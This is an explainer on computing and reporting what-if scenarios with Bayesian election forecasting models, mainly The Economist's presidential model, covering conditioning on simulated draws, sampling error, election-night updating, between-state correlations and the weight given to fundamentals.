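# Scenario analysis with a fitted Bayesian forecasting model: computing and reporting what-if predictions

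## What a what-if forecast is

In forecasting, scenario analysis means recomputing a model's prediction under a stated hypothetical. The hypothetical may be an event, such as a candidate losing a particular state, or a changed input, such as weaker economic growth than the official figures show. Macroeconomists use it to predict how an economy would change if interest rates followed a given path, and election forecasters use it to predict who would win if the polls were off by two points.

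Readers can easily mistake a scenario forecast for an improved version of the baseline forecast, because both are given as percentages. The baseline forecast is the model's prediction with no hypothetical imposed, averaged over all the uncertainty in the model. *Efficient scenario analysis in real-time Bayesian election forecasting via sequential meta-posterior sampling* (Han, Gelman and Vehtari, 2026) makes the same distinction for The Economist's US presidential election model. In that paper, the baseline is the forecast from the model's actual settings and data, and a scenario is a controlled departure from it.

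### Priors, posteriors and draws

A Bayesian model puts a probability distribution on every unknown quantity and revises it as data come in. Suppose a candidate's true support in some state is either 48% or 52%, and that before any poll the two values are equally likely. That starting distribution is the prior. A pollster then interviews 1,000 people and finds 510 for the candidate. This result is about five times as likely if true support is 52% as it is if true support is 48%, so the odds move from one to one to about five to one, which is 83% against 17%. The revised distribution is the posterior. Writing θ for the unknowns and y for the data, the rule is

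p(θ | y) ∝ p(θ) × p(y | θ),

or in words: the posterior is proportional to the prior times the probability of the data under each value of θ.

The posterior in this example concerns opinion on the day of the poll, and the election is still to come. Support may move in the meantime. For each possible value of θ the model therefore has a distribution of election results, and the predictive distribution averages these distributions, giving each value of θ its posterior weight:

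p(result | y) = ∫ p(result | θ) p(θ | y) dθ.

A real election model has hundreds or thousands of unknowns, and nobody can do that integral on paper, so forecasters simulate instead. FiftyPlusOne, an American polling and forecasting site, compares its own simulations to finding the odds of a full house in poker by dealing five cards a hundred thousand times and counting the full houses. Each simulated set of parameters and outcomes is called a draw. A candidate's chance of winning is the share of draws in which the candidate wins, and charts of electoral votes are tallies of the same draws.

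Each draw is a simulated election with results for every state, including Ohio and Michigan. If the model makes those two states move together, their results will mostly do so across the draws. Published forecasts usually report one state or one total at a time, which leaves out this relationship, though it is needed to answer what-if questions.

### The Economist's presidential model

The Economist ran the model in 2020 and, after a revision, in 2024. Morris, then a data journalist at the magazine, built it with Merlin Heidemanns and Andrew Gelman of Columbia University. The model first makes a national projection from economic and political fundamentals, then breaks that projection down by state, and finally adds the polls (Morris, 2020, *Innovations in poll aggregation and election forecasting*).

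The fundamentals are non-poll factors that have tracked past results, mainly the economy, the president's approval rating and incumbency. The projection adapts a formula by the political scientist Alan Abramowitz. In June 2024, before the model used any polls, the projection gave Joe Biden 50.5% of the two-party vote, compared with 49.4% in national polls at the time, according to The Economist's *Five months out, Donald Trump has a clear lead over Joe Biden*. The model then projects each state's result, largely from the state's past lean. Donald Trump won Florida by 3.3 points in 2020 while losing the national vote by 4.5, so Florida was 7.8 points to the right of the nation.

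These state projections serve as the prior for election day. In the notation of Han and colleagues,

μ_T ∼ MVN(m, Σ),

where μ_T is the list of the states' true levels of Democratic support on election day T, m is the list of projections, and MVN is the multivariate normal distribution, a bell curve for many quantities at once. The matrix Σ holds the size of the uncertainty in each state and the strength of the link between each pair. (The model works in log-odds, which keeps vote shares between 0 and 100%.)

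The model treats opinion before election day as a random walk, which changes by a small unpredictable step each day, and the steps are also correlated across states. The walk starts from the projection for election day and runs backward one day at a time toward the present, when the polls are taken. A June poll therefore informs the November forecast only through five months of possible drift, and the amount of drift determines how far the polls can move the forecast from the projection.

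A poll's expected result is not simply the state's true support on that day. For a state poll the model adds

- an error for that state, common to all polls of the state in that election year;
- effects of the polling firm, of the method (telephone or online) and of the population (likely voters or all adults), with a further term for whether the pollster corrects for one party's supporters answering less often;
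- random noise on top of ordinary sampling error.

The errors common to a state's polls matter most for scenarios. Heidemanns, Gelman and Morris (2020), in *An Updated Dynamic Bayesian Forecasting Model for the 2020 Election*, link these errors across states with a scaled version of the correlation matrix they use for opinion. They built that matrix from past state results and predictors such as education, set negative correlations to zero, and then raised all the correlations so that states tend to move together. If polls overstate the Democrats in Wisconsin, they probably do so in Michigan too. The prior for these errors has a mean of zero, meaning that polls are as likely to overstate one side as the other. Polls alone cannot test that assumption, because a polling average of 52% is equally consistent with true support of 52% and with true support of 50% plus a two-point error.

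Gelman (2024) explains in *Grappling with uncertainty in forecasting the 2024 U.S. presidential election* that the team changed the fundamentals for 2024 to allow for the economy's weaker effect on a polarized electorate, estimated the correlations between states more carefully, and allowed for more polling error. In a comment under that post, he estimates the remaining uncertainty about the average national polling bias at about 2.5 percentage points, even on election day.

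The model's baseline in its last forecast of 2020 was a 97% chance for Biden, from 20,000 draws. When the model launched in June 2024, the baseline was 34%, with 10,001 new draws a day. Both numbers average over polling error, drift and the uncertainty in the projection, but not over what the model leaves out. In 2020 that included the death or withdrawal of a nominee and any large gap between the votes people meant to cast and the official count. Gelman, Hullman and colleagues (2020) conclude in *Information, incentives, and goals in election forecasts* that all forecasts are conditional, since no model can include every factor. So even a baseline depends on assumptions, though nobody has chosen to vary them.

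### The baseline is an average of scenarios

A forecast of the 2026 congressional midterms shows how a baseline relates to its scenarios. On 3 August 2026, FiftyPlusOne's *Election forecast* (2026) gave the Democrats an 85% chance of winning the House of Representatives and a 55% chance of winning the Senate. Morris also built this model, but designed it differently from The Economist's. It blends three separate forecasts (polls, fundamentals and expert race ratings), then simulates 40,000 elections by adding errors of the size the method has made in the past. One of those errors is national and affects both chambers in the same simulation, so FiftyPlusOne could count how often each combination of House and Senate results occurred.

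| | Democrats win the Senate | Democrats fall short in the Senate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats win the House | 53% | 33% | 86% |
| Republicans hold the House | 2% | 12% | 14% |
| Total | 55% | 45% | 100% |

(The 86% in the table and the 85% in the headline differ only by rounding.)

The Democrats win the House in 86 of every 100 draws and both chambers in 53, so their chance of winning the Senate if they win the House is 53/86, about 62%. They win the Senate in 2 of the 14 draws in which they lose the House, about 14%. The two figures differ because the chambers share errors. If the chambers were independent, the Democrats would win both in about 47% of draws (0.86 × 0.55) rather than 53%, and knowing the House result would not change the Senate forecast.

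These divisions are sensitive to rounding. *Democrats strongly favored to take the House, Senate tilts Democratic* (Morris, 2026) puts the chance of winning both chambers at "just over 50%", and dividing 50 by 85 gives 59% instead of 62%. The 14% is even more sensitive, because the published 2% could stand for anything from 1.5% to 2.5%, which puts the chance of a Democratic Senate after a House defeat between about 11% and 18%. Counting draws is better than dividing published percentages, especially when the condition is rare.

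Now put the two scenarios back together, each weighted by the probability of its condition:

0.62 × 0.86 + 0.14 × 0.14 ≈ 0.53 + 0.02 = 0.55.

This is the baseline again, and it has to be. The law of total probability says that for any event A and any condition B,

P(A) = P(A | B) × P(B) + P(A | not B) × P(not B),

where P(A | B) is the probability of A given B. The same holds with many conditions in place of two, so long as exactly one of them must come true, and for expected vote shares as well as for probabilities.

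It follows that the baseline always lies between its scenarios, so if one of them is better for a party than the baseline, another must be worse. A campaign that advertises its 62% should also tell its supporters about the 14%. Working out a scenario adds no evidence. The 55% already includes the 62%, at a weight of 0.86, so it would be double counting to argue that because the Democrats will probably win the House, their "real" chance in the Senate is 62%. The forecast should change only when somebody learns whether the condition holds.

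*What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats* (Mesa, 2026) reports that the Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, with at least 54 Senate seats and, by an Associated Press estimate, about 255 in the House. That result does not make 62% a better forecast for August than 55%, because the House was still undecided in August. 62% would also have been the wrong number for someone who heard the House result first, because it averages over House wins of different sizes, from a bare majority of 218 seats to 255 or more. In FiftyPlusOne's draws, the Democrats became favorites to win both chambers only once their lead in the national House vote passed six or seven points. With a lead between about four points and that threshold, the likely result was a Democratic House and a Republican Senate. A 255-seat House majority suggests one of the scenarios more favorable to the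 Democrats.

The identity also applies over time. Gelman, Hullman and colleagues explain that a fully Bayesian forecast should equal the average of the forecasts that later data might lead to, which is called the martingale property. If forecasters can foresee that a candidate's polls will improve by October, today's forecast should already include the improvement. They concede that The Economist's 2020 model fell short of this. It used the current values of the economic and political indicators behind the fundamentals and had no distribution for their values in November. No draw from that baseline therefore included the economy souring by the fall, so that scenario had no weight. To study it, a forecaster would have had to change the model's inputs.

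### Three questions with the same wording

The questions "What if Biden loses Georgia?", "What if the polls are biased?" and "What if the party picks another nominee?" call for different operations, even though they sound alike. The averaging rule applies unchanged only to the question about Georgia.

To answer the Georgia question, the forecaster conditions on an event. This means leaving the model unchanged, supposing that the event has happened and working out what else then becomes likely. The simplest way is to keep only the draws in which the event happens. The Economist's 2020 forecast page gave the example that if Trump wins Minnesota, he will probably win Wisconsin too. The results are linked because a Trump win in Minnesota would be a sign that the polls had missed or that opinion had shifted, either of which would also show up in Wisconsin, not because one result causes the other.

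It is easy to confuse a conditional forecast with a baseline one. In June 2024, The Economist wrote that if Biden lost Arizona, Georgia and Nevada, he would need to win all of Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and gave him a 31% chance of winning those three. The 31% appears to be the baseline chance. The chance conditional on losing the other three states should be lower, because in scenarios where Biden loses them, he also does worse on average in the Midwest.

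The question about biased polls calls for input replacement, in which the forecaster changes a prior, a data point or a setting and recomputes the forecast. Han and colleagues changed the model's assumption that polling errors center on zero. Using the data available 14 days before the 2016 election, they moved the center by three quarters of a standard deviation, or about one percentage point in an evenly split state. This shifted substantial numbers of electoral votes, and they conclude that a headline such as an 80% chance of a Democratic victory can depend heavily on an assumption that no one can check from the polls. Forecasts made with different inputs need not average to the baseline. The model assigns no probability to the possibility that the prior should have been centered elsewhere, so anyone who wants to say how seriously to take the scenario needs a separate argument.

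Invented polls are a borderline case. Han and colleagues, for example, imagine an NBC telephone poll of registered voters that comes out at exactly 50–50. Adding it to the data amounts to conditioning on a result that has not arrived yet. If a forecaster ran the model with every result such a poll might have and weighted each forecast by the predictive probability of that result, the forecasts would average to the baseline. Altering the result of a poll that did take place is different, since the model already treats that result as known.

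Picking another nominee is an intervention, which means that someone makes a change and the circumstances that usually accompany it may be absent. In June 2024 the forecaster Nate Silver wrote that Biden would lose by seven points to a different Republican. Gelman (2024), in *How would the election turn out if Biden or Trump were replaced*, doubted that replacing Trump could make that much difference, which is 3.5 points of vote share. The post cites research from 1983 that put the advantage of a moderate nominee at about one point, the growth of polarization since then, and Trump's results in 2016 and 2020, which were roughly what economic and political conditions would have suggested.

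None of that evidence came from the forecasting model, although Gelman helped build it. The model had no term for the identity of the nominee. As Gelman acknowledged a few weeks later, it implicitly assumed that any replacement would do about as well as the original, so a forecast of "no difference" would only have restated that assumption. Adding withdrawals to the model would not have been enough either. Candidates tend to withdraw when they are losing, so Biden would already have been far behind in most of the draws where he withdrew. Conditioning on those draws would mix the effect of the new nominee with the bad polls that led to the change. A forecaster needs causal assumptions to separate the two.

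Biden left the race on 21 July, and The Economist's model went inactive until the magazine relaunched it for Harris against Trump. The relaunched model showed close to a toss-up with a slight lean to Harris, according to MNI's *Relaunched Economist Forecast Model Shows Presidential Race A Toss Up*. Silver kept a separate model going by using only polls whose interviews began on 28 June or later, as his *How the election model handles a candidate swap* describes. Polls of Harris against Trump had been scarce until Biden's debate with Trump at the end of June. After the debate, pollsters saw that Biden might have to drop out and began asking about Harris in earnest, so forecasters had data on the new race by the time they needed it.

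## Conditioning on a hypothetical outcome

A forecaster conditions on Biden losing Georgia by keeping only the draws in which he loses it. Gelman and Silver, in *What Do We Know at 7 PM on Election Night?*, applied this method to Silver's forecast of the 2008 presidential election. Their table had 10,000 rows, one for each simulated election, and 51 columns, one for each state and the District of Columbia. Each row contains all 51 results, so filtering on one result updates the forecast for every state and for the election as a whole.

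For any outcome Z and condition A,

P(Z | A) ≈ (number of draws in which both Z and A occur) / (number of draws in which A occurs).

The midterm example applied this formula to rounded percentages instead of counts, dividing 53 by 86. Dividing the formula's denominator by the total number of draws gives the probability of the scenario. Dan and Ric Fernholz's website, *Election Scenario Explorer*, applies the formula to The Economist's published draws. It displays the scenario's probability above the map as readers click on states to assign them to a party.

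### How many draws are left

A conditional forecast is a proportion in a limited number of draws, so it has sampling error, as a poll does. If n draws satisfy the condition and Z occurs in a share p of them, the standard error is about

√(p(1 − p)/n).

The n here is the number of draws kept, which may be far smaller than the number the forecaster started with. (The formula also assumes independent draws. If successive draws resemble each other, as they often do in the output of a Bayesian fitting program, n should be the effective sample size.)

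Kremp, who had a model of the 2016 race between Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, published a short program that reports n and the standard error with every answer. Its worked examples add one condition at a time:

| Conditions so far | Draws kept | Clinton wins the election | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100,000 | 90% | 0.1 |
| Clinton wins New Hampshire | 95,626 | 93% | 0.1 |
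| and Trump wins Pennsylvania | 4,071 | 25% | 0.7 |
| and Trump wins Ohio | 3,949 | 22% | 0.7 |
| and Clinton gets 49–52% in Florida | 2,330 | 37% | 1.0 |
| and Clinton gets 51–54% in Nevada | 1,113 | 74% | 1.3 |

Conditioning on a Trump win in Pennsylvania discards most of the draws, because the model gave that outcome a low probability. Conditioning on a Trump win in Ohio discards very few, since he already wins it in about 97% of the draws remaining at that point. When Kremp ran the last query again with new random draws, the answer was 73% from 1,062 draws. A one-point difference between two scenarios of this size is too small to interpret.

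The error can be much larger. Chernov, Elenev and Song (2025), in *The Comovement of Voter Preferences*, combined polls, economic data and betting-market prices in a model of the 2024 election and simulated ten competitive states 10,000 times. Kamala Harris won Florida in 0.7% of the simulations. They report that if she won Florida, her probability of winning Arizona would be 0.746. All the probabilities they report conditional on a Harris win in Florida are multiples of 1/71, so they evidently come from 71 draws. The standard error of the Arizona estimate is therefore about 0.05, which makes its second and third decimal places noise.

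### Winning a state and winning it by a given margin

"Trump wins Florida" includes every winning margin from the narrowest to a landslide, and a forecast conditional on it averages over all of them. Conditioning on a vote share is usually more informative. Gelman and Silver compared the two approaches on the night before the 2008 election, when the baseline forecast gave Barack Obama a 96% chance against John McCain. They wanted to know what a television viewer could conclude at 7 PM Eastern time, when polls closed in six states.

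Suppose first that the networks announced only the winner of each state. Obama would most likely win Virginia and lose Indiana and Georgia (probability 66%), which would raise his chance of winning the election to 99%. If McCain won all three states (probability 7%), the race would be nearly even, at 47% for Obama, 49% for McCain and 4% for a tie.

Suppose instead that viewers knew the margins. Gelman and Silver averaged them over five of the six states, leaving out small and heavily Democratic Vermont. McCain's expected lead in this average was 5.7 points. In 2,800 of the 10,000 draws, his lead was within a point of that, and Obama won the election in all of them. Averaged margins are not always better evidence than the winners alone, because the average doesn't show how McCain did in Virginia, the state he needed. An average lead of 12 points would have given him only a 38% chance of winning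 the election, less than the 49% he would have had from winning Virginia, Indiana and Georgia by any amount.

Because vote shares are continuous, the probability that any draw exactly matches an observed share is zero, as Yao (2021) points out in *Two approaches for online updates in the election forecast*. The usual remedy is to accept draws that come close. To condition on McCain winning Kentucky by 14 points, Gelman and Silver would keep every draw in which he wins it by 13 to 15.

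### Biden's Florida result in 2020

On 4 November 2020, with several states still counting, Gelman did this with The Economist's model. The final forecast had put Biden's share of the two-party vote in Florida at 51.7%, with a 95% interval from 47.8% to 55.5%. Newspapers were now reporting 48.2%. Gelman kept the draws in which Biden's Florida share was within half a point of 48.2%, because conditioning only on a Biden loss there would have ignored what was already known about its size.

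In those draws Biden's average share of the national vote was 52.5%, down from 54.4% in the baseline, and his chance of winning the election was 78%, down from about 97%. (Gelman counted 269 electoral votes as a win, one fewer than usual, because Biden appeared to have picked up a contested electoral vote in Nebraska.)

Half a point was a sensible choice, as a rough calculation shows. The 95% interval for Florida implies a standard deviation of about 2 points. If the distribution was roughly normal, bands of different widths around 48.2% would have had these effects on a set of 20,000 draws:

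| Band around 48.2% | Draws kept | Average Florida share in them | Standard error of a 78% win probability (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.1 points | about 170 | 48.2% | 3.1 |
| ±0.5 points | about 890 | 48.3% | 1.4 |
| ±2 points | about 4,500 | 49.1% | 0.6 |

The narrow band matches the condition closely but leaves too few draws. The wide band leaves plenty, but most of them come from its upper end, closer to the original forecast, so the resulting prediction is effectively conditional on a Biden share of 49.1%. This bias grows as the observed result gets further from the forecast. A forecaster who starts with more draws can use a narrower band.

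Gelman then added five results that news organizations had already called: Trump's wins in Iowa, Ohio and Texas, and Biden's in Minnesota and New Hampshire. He required each winner to have at least 51%, reasoning that the organizations would not have called closer races so soon. For the main states still undecided, Biden's chances changed as follows:

| | Florida near 48.2% | With the five calls added |
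|---|---|---|
| Arizona | 27% | 17% |
| Georgia | 30% | 22% |
| North Carolina | 33% | 22% |
| Nevada | 76% | 68% |
| Pennsylvania | 70% | 74% |
| Michigan | 90% | 96% |
| Wisconsin | 89% | 96% |

Biden's overall chance of winning went from 78% to 79%, a change small enough to be simulation noise, and his expected national share went from 52.5% to 52.2%. None of the five calls was a surprise, since after Florida the model already gave each of these winners an 89% to 94% chance. Although his overall chance barely changed, his chances in individual states moved in opposite directions. Presumably Trump's clear win in Texas lowered Biden's chance in Arizona, while Biden's clear win in Minnesota raised his chance in Wisconsin.

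Gelman presented these figures as the implications of a model with known problems, not as predictions. Biden later won Arizona and Georgia.

### Why Florida moved the national forecast by two points

With two states and a normal distribution, anyone can do the calculation without simulation. Let X be a candidate's share in Florida and Y the share in another state. Their means are m_X and m_Y, their standard deviations s_X and s_Y, and the correlation between them is ρ. Split Y's departure from its mean into a part proportional to X's departure and a remainder e:

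Y − m_Y = b(X − m_X) + e.

Now choose b so that e is uncorrelated with X. Taking the covariance of both sides with X gives ρ s_X s_Y = b s_X², so b = ρ s_Y/s_X, which is the slope of a regression of Y on X. When two quantities are jointly normal, being uncorrelated makes them independent. Learning X therefore reveals nothing about e, whose mean stays at zero, and

E(Y | X = x) = m_Y + ρ (s_Y/s_X)(x − m_X).

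Conditioning on a hypothetical result x in one state shifts the expected result Y in the other by the regression slope times the difference between x and the mean forecast for the first state. It also reduces the standard deviation of Y from s_Y to s_Y√(1 − ρ²), whatever the value of x.

The same formula holds with the national vote as Y. Florida came in 3.5 points below its forecast and the expected national vote fell by 1.9 points, so the slope was about 0.55. The model's 95% interval for the national vote, 51.6% to 57.1%, implies a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, compared with 2 for Florida, so the correlation between the Florida and national votes must have been nearly 0.8.

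We can also use the formula to compare conditioning on a specific vote share with conditioning only on a loss. Across all draws in which Biden loses Florida, his average share there would be about 48.9%, again assuming a normal distribution. That is 2.8 points below the forecast, compared with 3.5 for the specific share, so his expected national share would fall to about 52.9% instead of 52.5%.

The results of Chernov and colleagues show the effects of both surprise and slope. Harris had a 97.7% chance of winning Virginia, so supposing a win there raised her chance in Pennsylvania only from 12.2% to 12.5%. Supposing a win in Wisconsin, where she had a 24% chance, raised it to 50.7%. Wins in North Carolina and Pennsylvania were about equally surprising, with chances of 11% and 12%, but the two states had different links to other states. In the simulations, a win in Pennsylvania made a win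 in Wisconsin certain and gave her an 81% chance in Nevada. A win in North Carolina gave her an 84% chance in Wisconsin and a 94% chance in Nevada.

### When almost no draws remain

A few conditions together can be so unlikely that no draw satisfies them all. In Gelman and Silver's 10,000 simulations, Obama won Virginia and Georgia while losing Indiana less than 1% of the time, and several other combinations never occurred. An event that never occurs in 10,000 independent draws could still have a probability as high as about 0.03% under the model.

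More draws are the simplest cure if the model is cheap to simulate. Otherwise a forecaster can replace the draws with a multivariate normal distribution that has the same means, variances and correlations. For exact vote shares, the two-state formula then extends to any number of states. If A is the set of states with known results x_A, and B the rest,

E(Y_B | x_A) = m_B + Σ_BA Σ_AA⁻¹ (x_A − m_A),

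where Σ_AA holds the variances and covariances among the known states and Σ_BA their covariances with the others. No band is necessary and no draws are lost.

This formula does not apply directly when the conditions are wins or ranges, but the forecaster can still generate as many new draws as needed from the normal distribution. Kremp's program does this by fitting a normal distribution to 4,000 draws of the original model, then generating new draws in batches of 100,000 until at least 1,000 meet the conditions. The small standard errors it prints therefore cover only the last step and leave out any error in the normal approximation.

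The normal approximation is least accurate in unlikely scenarios, where forecasters most need it. Yao notes that a normal distribution cannot reproduce heavy tails (a larger share of extreme results) and that states may be correlated differently in extreme elections than in ordinary ones. If large polling misses tend to hit every state at once, a normal approximation based on the overall correlation will understate how much a shock in New York should change the forecast for California.

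Another way is to direct the simulation toward outcomes that meet the condition. Kremp calls the filtering algorithm "arguably dumb" and suggests Stan, a program for fitting Bayesian models, whose sampler adapts which possible outcomes it explores. The analyst writes the condition into the model and samples again, so that the program simulates only elections that meet it. Each new scenario needs its own run. A precise answer about a very rare event is still only as accurate as the model's tails, for which past elections offer little evidence. Gelman and Silver deliberately did not address one-in-a-thousand events.

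### Updating a forecast on election night

On election night, the same programs produce live forecasts by conditioning on actual results instead of hypothetical ones. Morris (2020) adapted Kremp's program to The Economist's draws in the script *election_night_live_model.R*. The user enters the states each candidate has won, or a range for a vote share, and the script stops with a warning if it rejects more than 99.99% of its draws.

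Morris also added random noise to the draws before using them, a step described in a code comment as "really hacky". The noise had one component shared by all states, with a standard deviation of 1 point, and a separate component for each state, with a standard deviation of 2 points. He wanted to weaken the correlations so that the live forecast could cope with very implausible results, and he accepted that this would push the opening forecast toward 50–50. For example, if two states each have a standard deviation of 2 points and a correlation of 0.8, the noise lowers the correlation to about 0.47. Under the regression formula, a 3.5-point surprise in one state then shifts the other by 1.6 points instead of 2.8.

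Other forecasters have let readers do the same thing with buttons. In 2020, McCartan offered a button for each of fifteen decisive states and suggested that readers use them as networks called each state. In 2024, 538 built a simulator that ABC News used on air, and once it was obvious that Trump would win Florida and North Carolina, the anchors could report that his chance of winning the election had risen to around 80%. The 2026 congressional forecast by Ebanks, Katz and King, in *ElectIt*, lets readers call individual races and see how the odds change. Silver abandoned his live 2024 model during election night because his team of two was spending its time fixing code, according to The Daily Beast's *Nate Silver Gives Up on His Prediction Model*.

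Grayzel's *Election Night Live Tracker* shows that simply filtering simulations can give a decisive result. Of 100,000 simulations from the day before the 2024 election, 33,006 agreed with the states called for Trump by 1:41 AM, including Pennsylvania. Harris won 0.33% of those, or about 110. The simulation standard error is about 0.03 percentage points, but it doesn't measure whether the model was right about such an unlikely outcome.

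These tools need final results or firm calls, and for much of election night neither exists. Gelman and Silver admitted that their advice for 2008 was useless in practice, because the networks showed partial counts, such as those from 14% of Virginia's precincts, and did not call states immediately at 7 PM. They suggested that broadcasters also report how the same precincts had voted in the previous election, so viewers could see the swing.

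Partial counts have their own errors, which may be correlated across states. In 2016, Gelman and Kremp updated their forecast with estimates based on early-voting tallies. They allowed for correlated errors in the state forecasts but treated the errors in the early-vote estimates as independent. They therefore counted tallies that leaned the same way in several states as separate pieces of evidence, and the probabilities came out close to 100%. Gelman (2016), in *Election forecasting updating error*, identifies the independence assumption as a key mistake.

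Later systems model the count separately. *Election Night 2026*, by Morris, describes a system for the 2026 midterms that again started from 40,000 pre-election simulations, but gave more weight to those that agreed with the results instead of dropping the rest. This lets a result count as evidence before it is exact. A second model compared results in counties that had finished counting with the previous presidential vote there, and it had more influence on a race as more of the race's counties finished. Morris did not extrapolate from running totals because the ballots counted last often lean differently from those counted first. *Election modeling in 2024*, by Cherian, Bronner and Candès, uses the count itself, combining the shifts seen in counties so far with a model of how the counting proceeds.

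### Where the correlations come from

Filtering can only reveal relationships already in the draws. In The Economist's model, the slope of 0.55 between Florida and the nation depended on the correlation matrix the modelers chose. With weaker correlations, the same 48.2% in Florida would have left Biden's chance above 78%.

Chernov and colleagues measured how much this matters by setting the correlations among their ten states to zero while keeping each state's own probability the same. Trump's baseline chance rose from 84.2% to 96.8%, because Harris could no longer benefit from a polling miss that helped her everywhere. The conditional forecasts changed far more. With correlations, Harris won the election in every draw in which she won Pennsylvania, but without them, her chance of winning the election given a win in Pennsylvania was 19.5%, because the state added 19 electoral votes without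 improving her prospects elsewhere.

Zero correlation is an extreme case, but smaller changes to a model can also shift its conditional forecasts. In the first version of their paper, Chernov, Elenev and Song (2024) gave Harris a 23% chance of winning Pennsylvania, rising to 98% if she won Arizona and 88% if she won Georgia. The January 2025 version used polls and prices up to almost the same date, but its baseline was 12% and its conditional figures were 97% and 79%. Other published models have linked states in ways that produced plainly implausible conditional forecasts.

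Yao suggests one way to make a live forecast less dependent on the original model. As results arrive, treat each state's actual share as

actual share = forecast share + β₀ + ε,

where β₀ is a polling bias common to all states and ε is an error for each state, correlated across states as in the model's draws. The early results then provide an estimate of β₀, and the forecaster can apply it to the states still to report. This lets the forecast respond to a nationwide miss for which the model had not allowed, though the errors specific to each state still follow the original correlations.

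## Replacing the fundamentals-based projection

Every draw from The Economist's model starts from the same fundamentals-based projection, so the forecaster has to replace that projection to predict what would happen if the economy were weaker. How far the forecast then moves depends on how much weight the projection has relative to the polls. A simplified model with a single national vote share shows where that weight comes from.

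### Averaging the projection with the polls

Let θ be a candidate's share of the two-party vote on election day. The fundamentals supply the prior, a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s₀. The polls average y, and their standard deviation s covers everything that could separate that average from the result: sampling noise, polling error and changes of opinion before the election. Bayes's rule multiplies the two bell curves:

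p(θ | y) ∝ exp(−(θ − m)²/2s₀²) × exp(−(y − θ)²/2s²).

Adding the exponents and collecting the terms in θ gives

−½ [θ²(1/s₀² + 1/s²) − 2θ(m/s₀² + y/s²)] + constant,

which is the exponent of another normal distribution, with

variance = 1/(1/s₀² + 1/s²),

mean = (m/s₀² + y/s²) / (1/s₀² + 1/s²).

The forecast is an average of the projection and the polls, each weighted by its precision, which is the reciprocal of its variance. If w is the projection's share of the total precision, the forecast's mean is wm + (1 − w)y.

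Suppose the fundamentals-based projection gives a candidate 54% of the vote with a standard deviation of 3 points, and the polls give 50% with a standard deviation of 2. The precisions are 1/9 and 1/4, so the weight on the fundamentals, w, is 4/13, or about 0.31. The combined forecast is 51.2% with a standard deviation of 1.7, smaller than either source's, and the candidate has a 77% chance of a majority.

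Replacing the 54 with 52 lowers the forecast by 0.31 × 2, or about 0.6 points, to 50.6%, and lowers the chance of a majority to 64%. The standard deviation stays at 1.7 because m does not appear in the formula for the variance.

A forecaster can also keep the projection at 54% and change how much to trust it:

| Standard deviation of the projection | Weight on the projection | Forecast with polls at 50% | Chance of a majority | Chance of a majority with polls at 54% |
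|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 points | 64% | 52.6% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 3 points | 31% | 51.2% | 77% | 99.2% |
| 6 points | 10% | 50.4% | 58% | 98.2% |
| Projection ignored | 0% | 50.0% | 50% | 97.7% |

With polls at 50%, a less certain projection lowers the candidate's chances mainly because the forecast moves toward the polls. With polls at 54%, the forecast is already centered on them, so only its spread changes. Even ignoring the projection then lowers the candidate's chances by less than two percentage points.

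### When the projection matters

The projection has most influence early in the campaign, when polls are a poor guide to the result. According to *Grappling with uncertainty in forecasting the 2024 U.S. presidential election*, The Economist's model built on an earlier one, which Lock and Gelman (2010) described in *Bayesian Combination of State Polls and Election Forecasts*. They compared Gallup polls from 1952 to 2004 with the election results and subtracted the variance due to sampling. The remaining variance grew by about 0.0008 for each additional month between the poll and the election, with vote shares written as proportions.

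For the 2008 prior they used a projection by Douglas Hibbs, based on income growth and American military deaths. It gave Barack Obama 53.75%, and its predictions for 14 earlier elections had missed with a standard deviation of 2.1 points. Lock and Gelman report the weights for February and October, and their formula supplies the rest:

| Time of the polls | Standard deviation of the polls as a guide to the result | Weight on the polls | Effect of cutting the projection by 2 points |
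|---|---|---|---|
| February | 8.6 points | 6% | −1.9 points |
| June | 6.3 points | 10% | −1.8 points |
| August | 4.9 points | 15% | −1.7 points |
| October | 2.8 points | 35% | −1.3 points |

These weights apply to the national vote. For each state's position relative to the nation, Lock and Gelman used the 2004 result as the prior, and polls outweighed it much sooner. The polls' weight was about 0.4 in February and would have been about 0.9 in October. So a what-if about the national economy can still matter late in the campaign, when the order of the states is nearly settled.

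The variances also depend on which years of data are used to estimate them. A forecaster who expects smaller swings than in the past will trust early polls more, and differing assumptions about swings explain part of the disagreement among the 2024 forecasts, according to *My comments on Nate Silver's comments on the Fivethirtyeight election forecast* (2024).

Models also differ in how much the projection affects the forecast on election day. 538 planned to give the polls a weight of 98.5% by election day in 2024, so a two-point change in the fundamentals would have moved its forecast by only 0.03 points. It allowed for a polling miss by adding random error to the simulations, which did not affect the weights. The Economist's model instead estimates the polling error. A gap between the polls and the fundamentals is some evidence of such an error, so the projection still affects the forecast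 on election day.

The number of polls also matters, but forecasts for heavily polled states don't always respond less. Han and colleagues ran The Economist's model as of 90 days before the 2016 election and gradually moved the projection for California up and down. California's forecast moved visibly, although the state had plenty of polls, while the forecasts for Ohio and Arkansas hardly changed. Frequent polling could explain Ohio's result, but Arkansas had only one state poll. Han and colleagues suspect that the prior links Arkansas only weakly to California.

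There is another reason to be careful when changing one state alone. Suppose two states each have a projection with a standard deviation of 3 points, the correlation between them is 0.8, and only California has polls, with a standard deviation of 2. By the regression formula from the previous section, the other state's forecast is

its projection + 0.55 × (California's polls − California's projection),

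where 0.55 is 0.8 × 9/(9 + 4). Raising California's projection by 2 points makes the same polls look like a disappointment for the candidate, which lowers the forecast in the other state by 1.1 points. Someone who means "the economy is helping this candidate everywhere" has to raise all the projections together.

Han and colleagues also multiplied the prior's whole covariance matrix by factors between 0.8 and 1.25, which changes the standard deviations by roughly a tenth. The forecasts generally favored the Democrats more than the fundamentals did, and a tighter prior pulled them back toward the fundamentals, most clearly in Utah. A looser prior raised the Democratic forecast in Arkansas. Forecasts changed less in states with many polls. Changing the size of the random walk's daily steps had mixed effects, so they recommend scaling the prior instead to shift trust between polls and fundamentals.

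### Five ways to lower Biden's 96%

Just before the November 2020 election, The Economist's model gave Biden a 96% chance of winning, and Gelman was not sure he believed it. He listed five changes that would lower the number:

1. Shift the fundamentals-based projection.
2. Change which polls the model includes or how it adjusts them.
3. Widen the middle of the forecast, by assuming larger polling errors, larger swings or more doubt about whose votes would count.
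4. Lengthen only the tails, for example by allowing a 1% chance that Biden's share would be below 48% or above 60%.
5. Move the forecast in one direction to reflect something outside the polls and fundamentals, such as officials or courts rejecting ballots.

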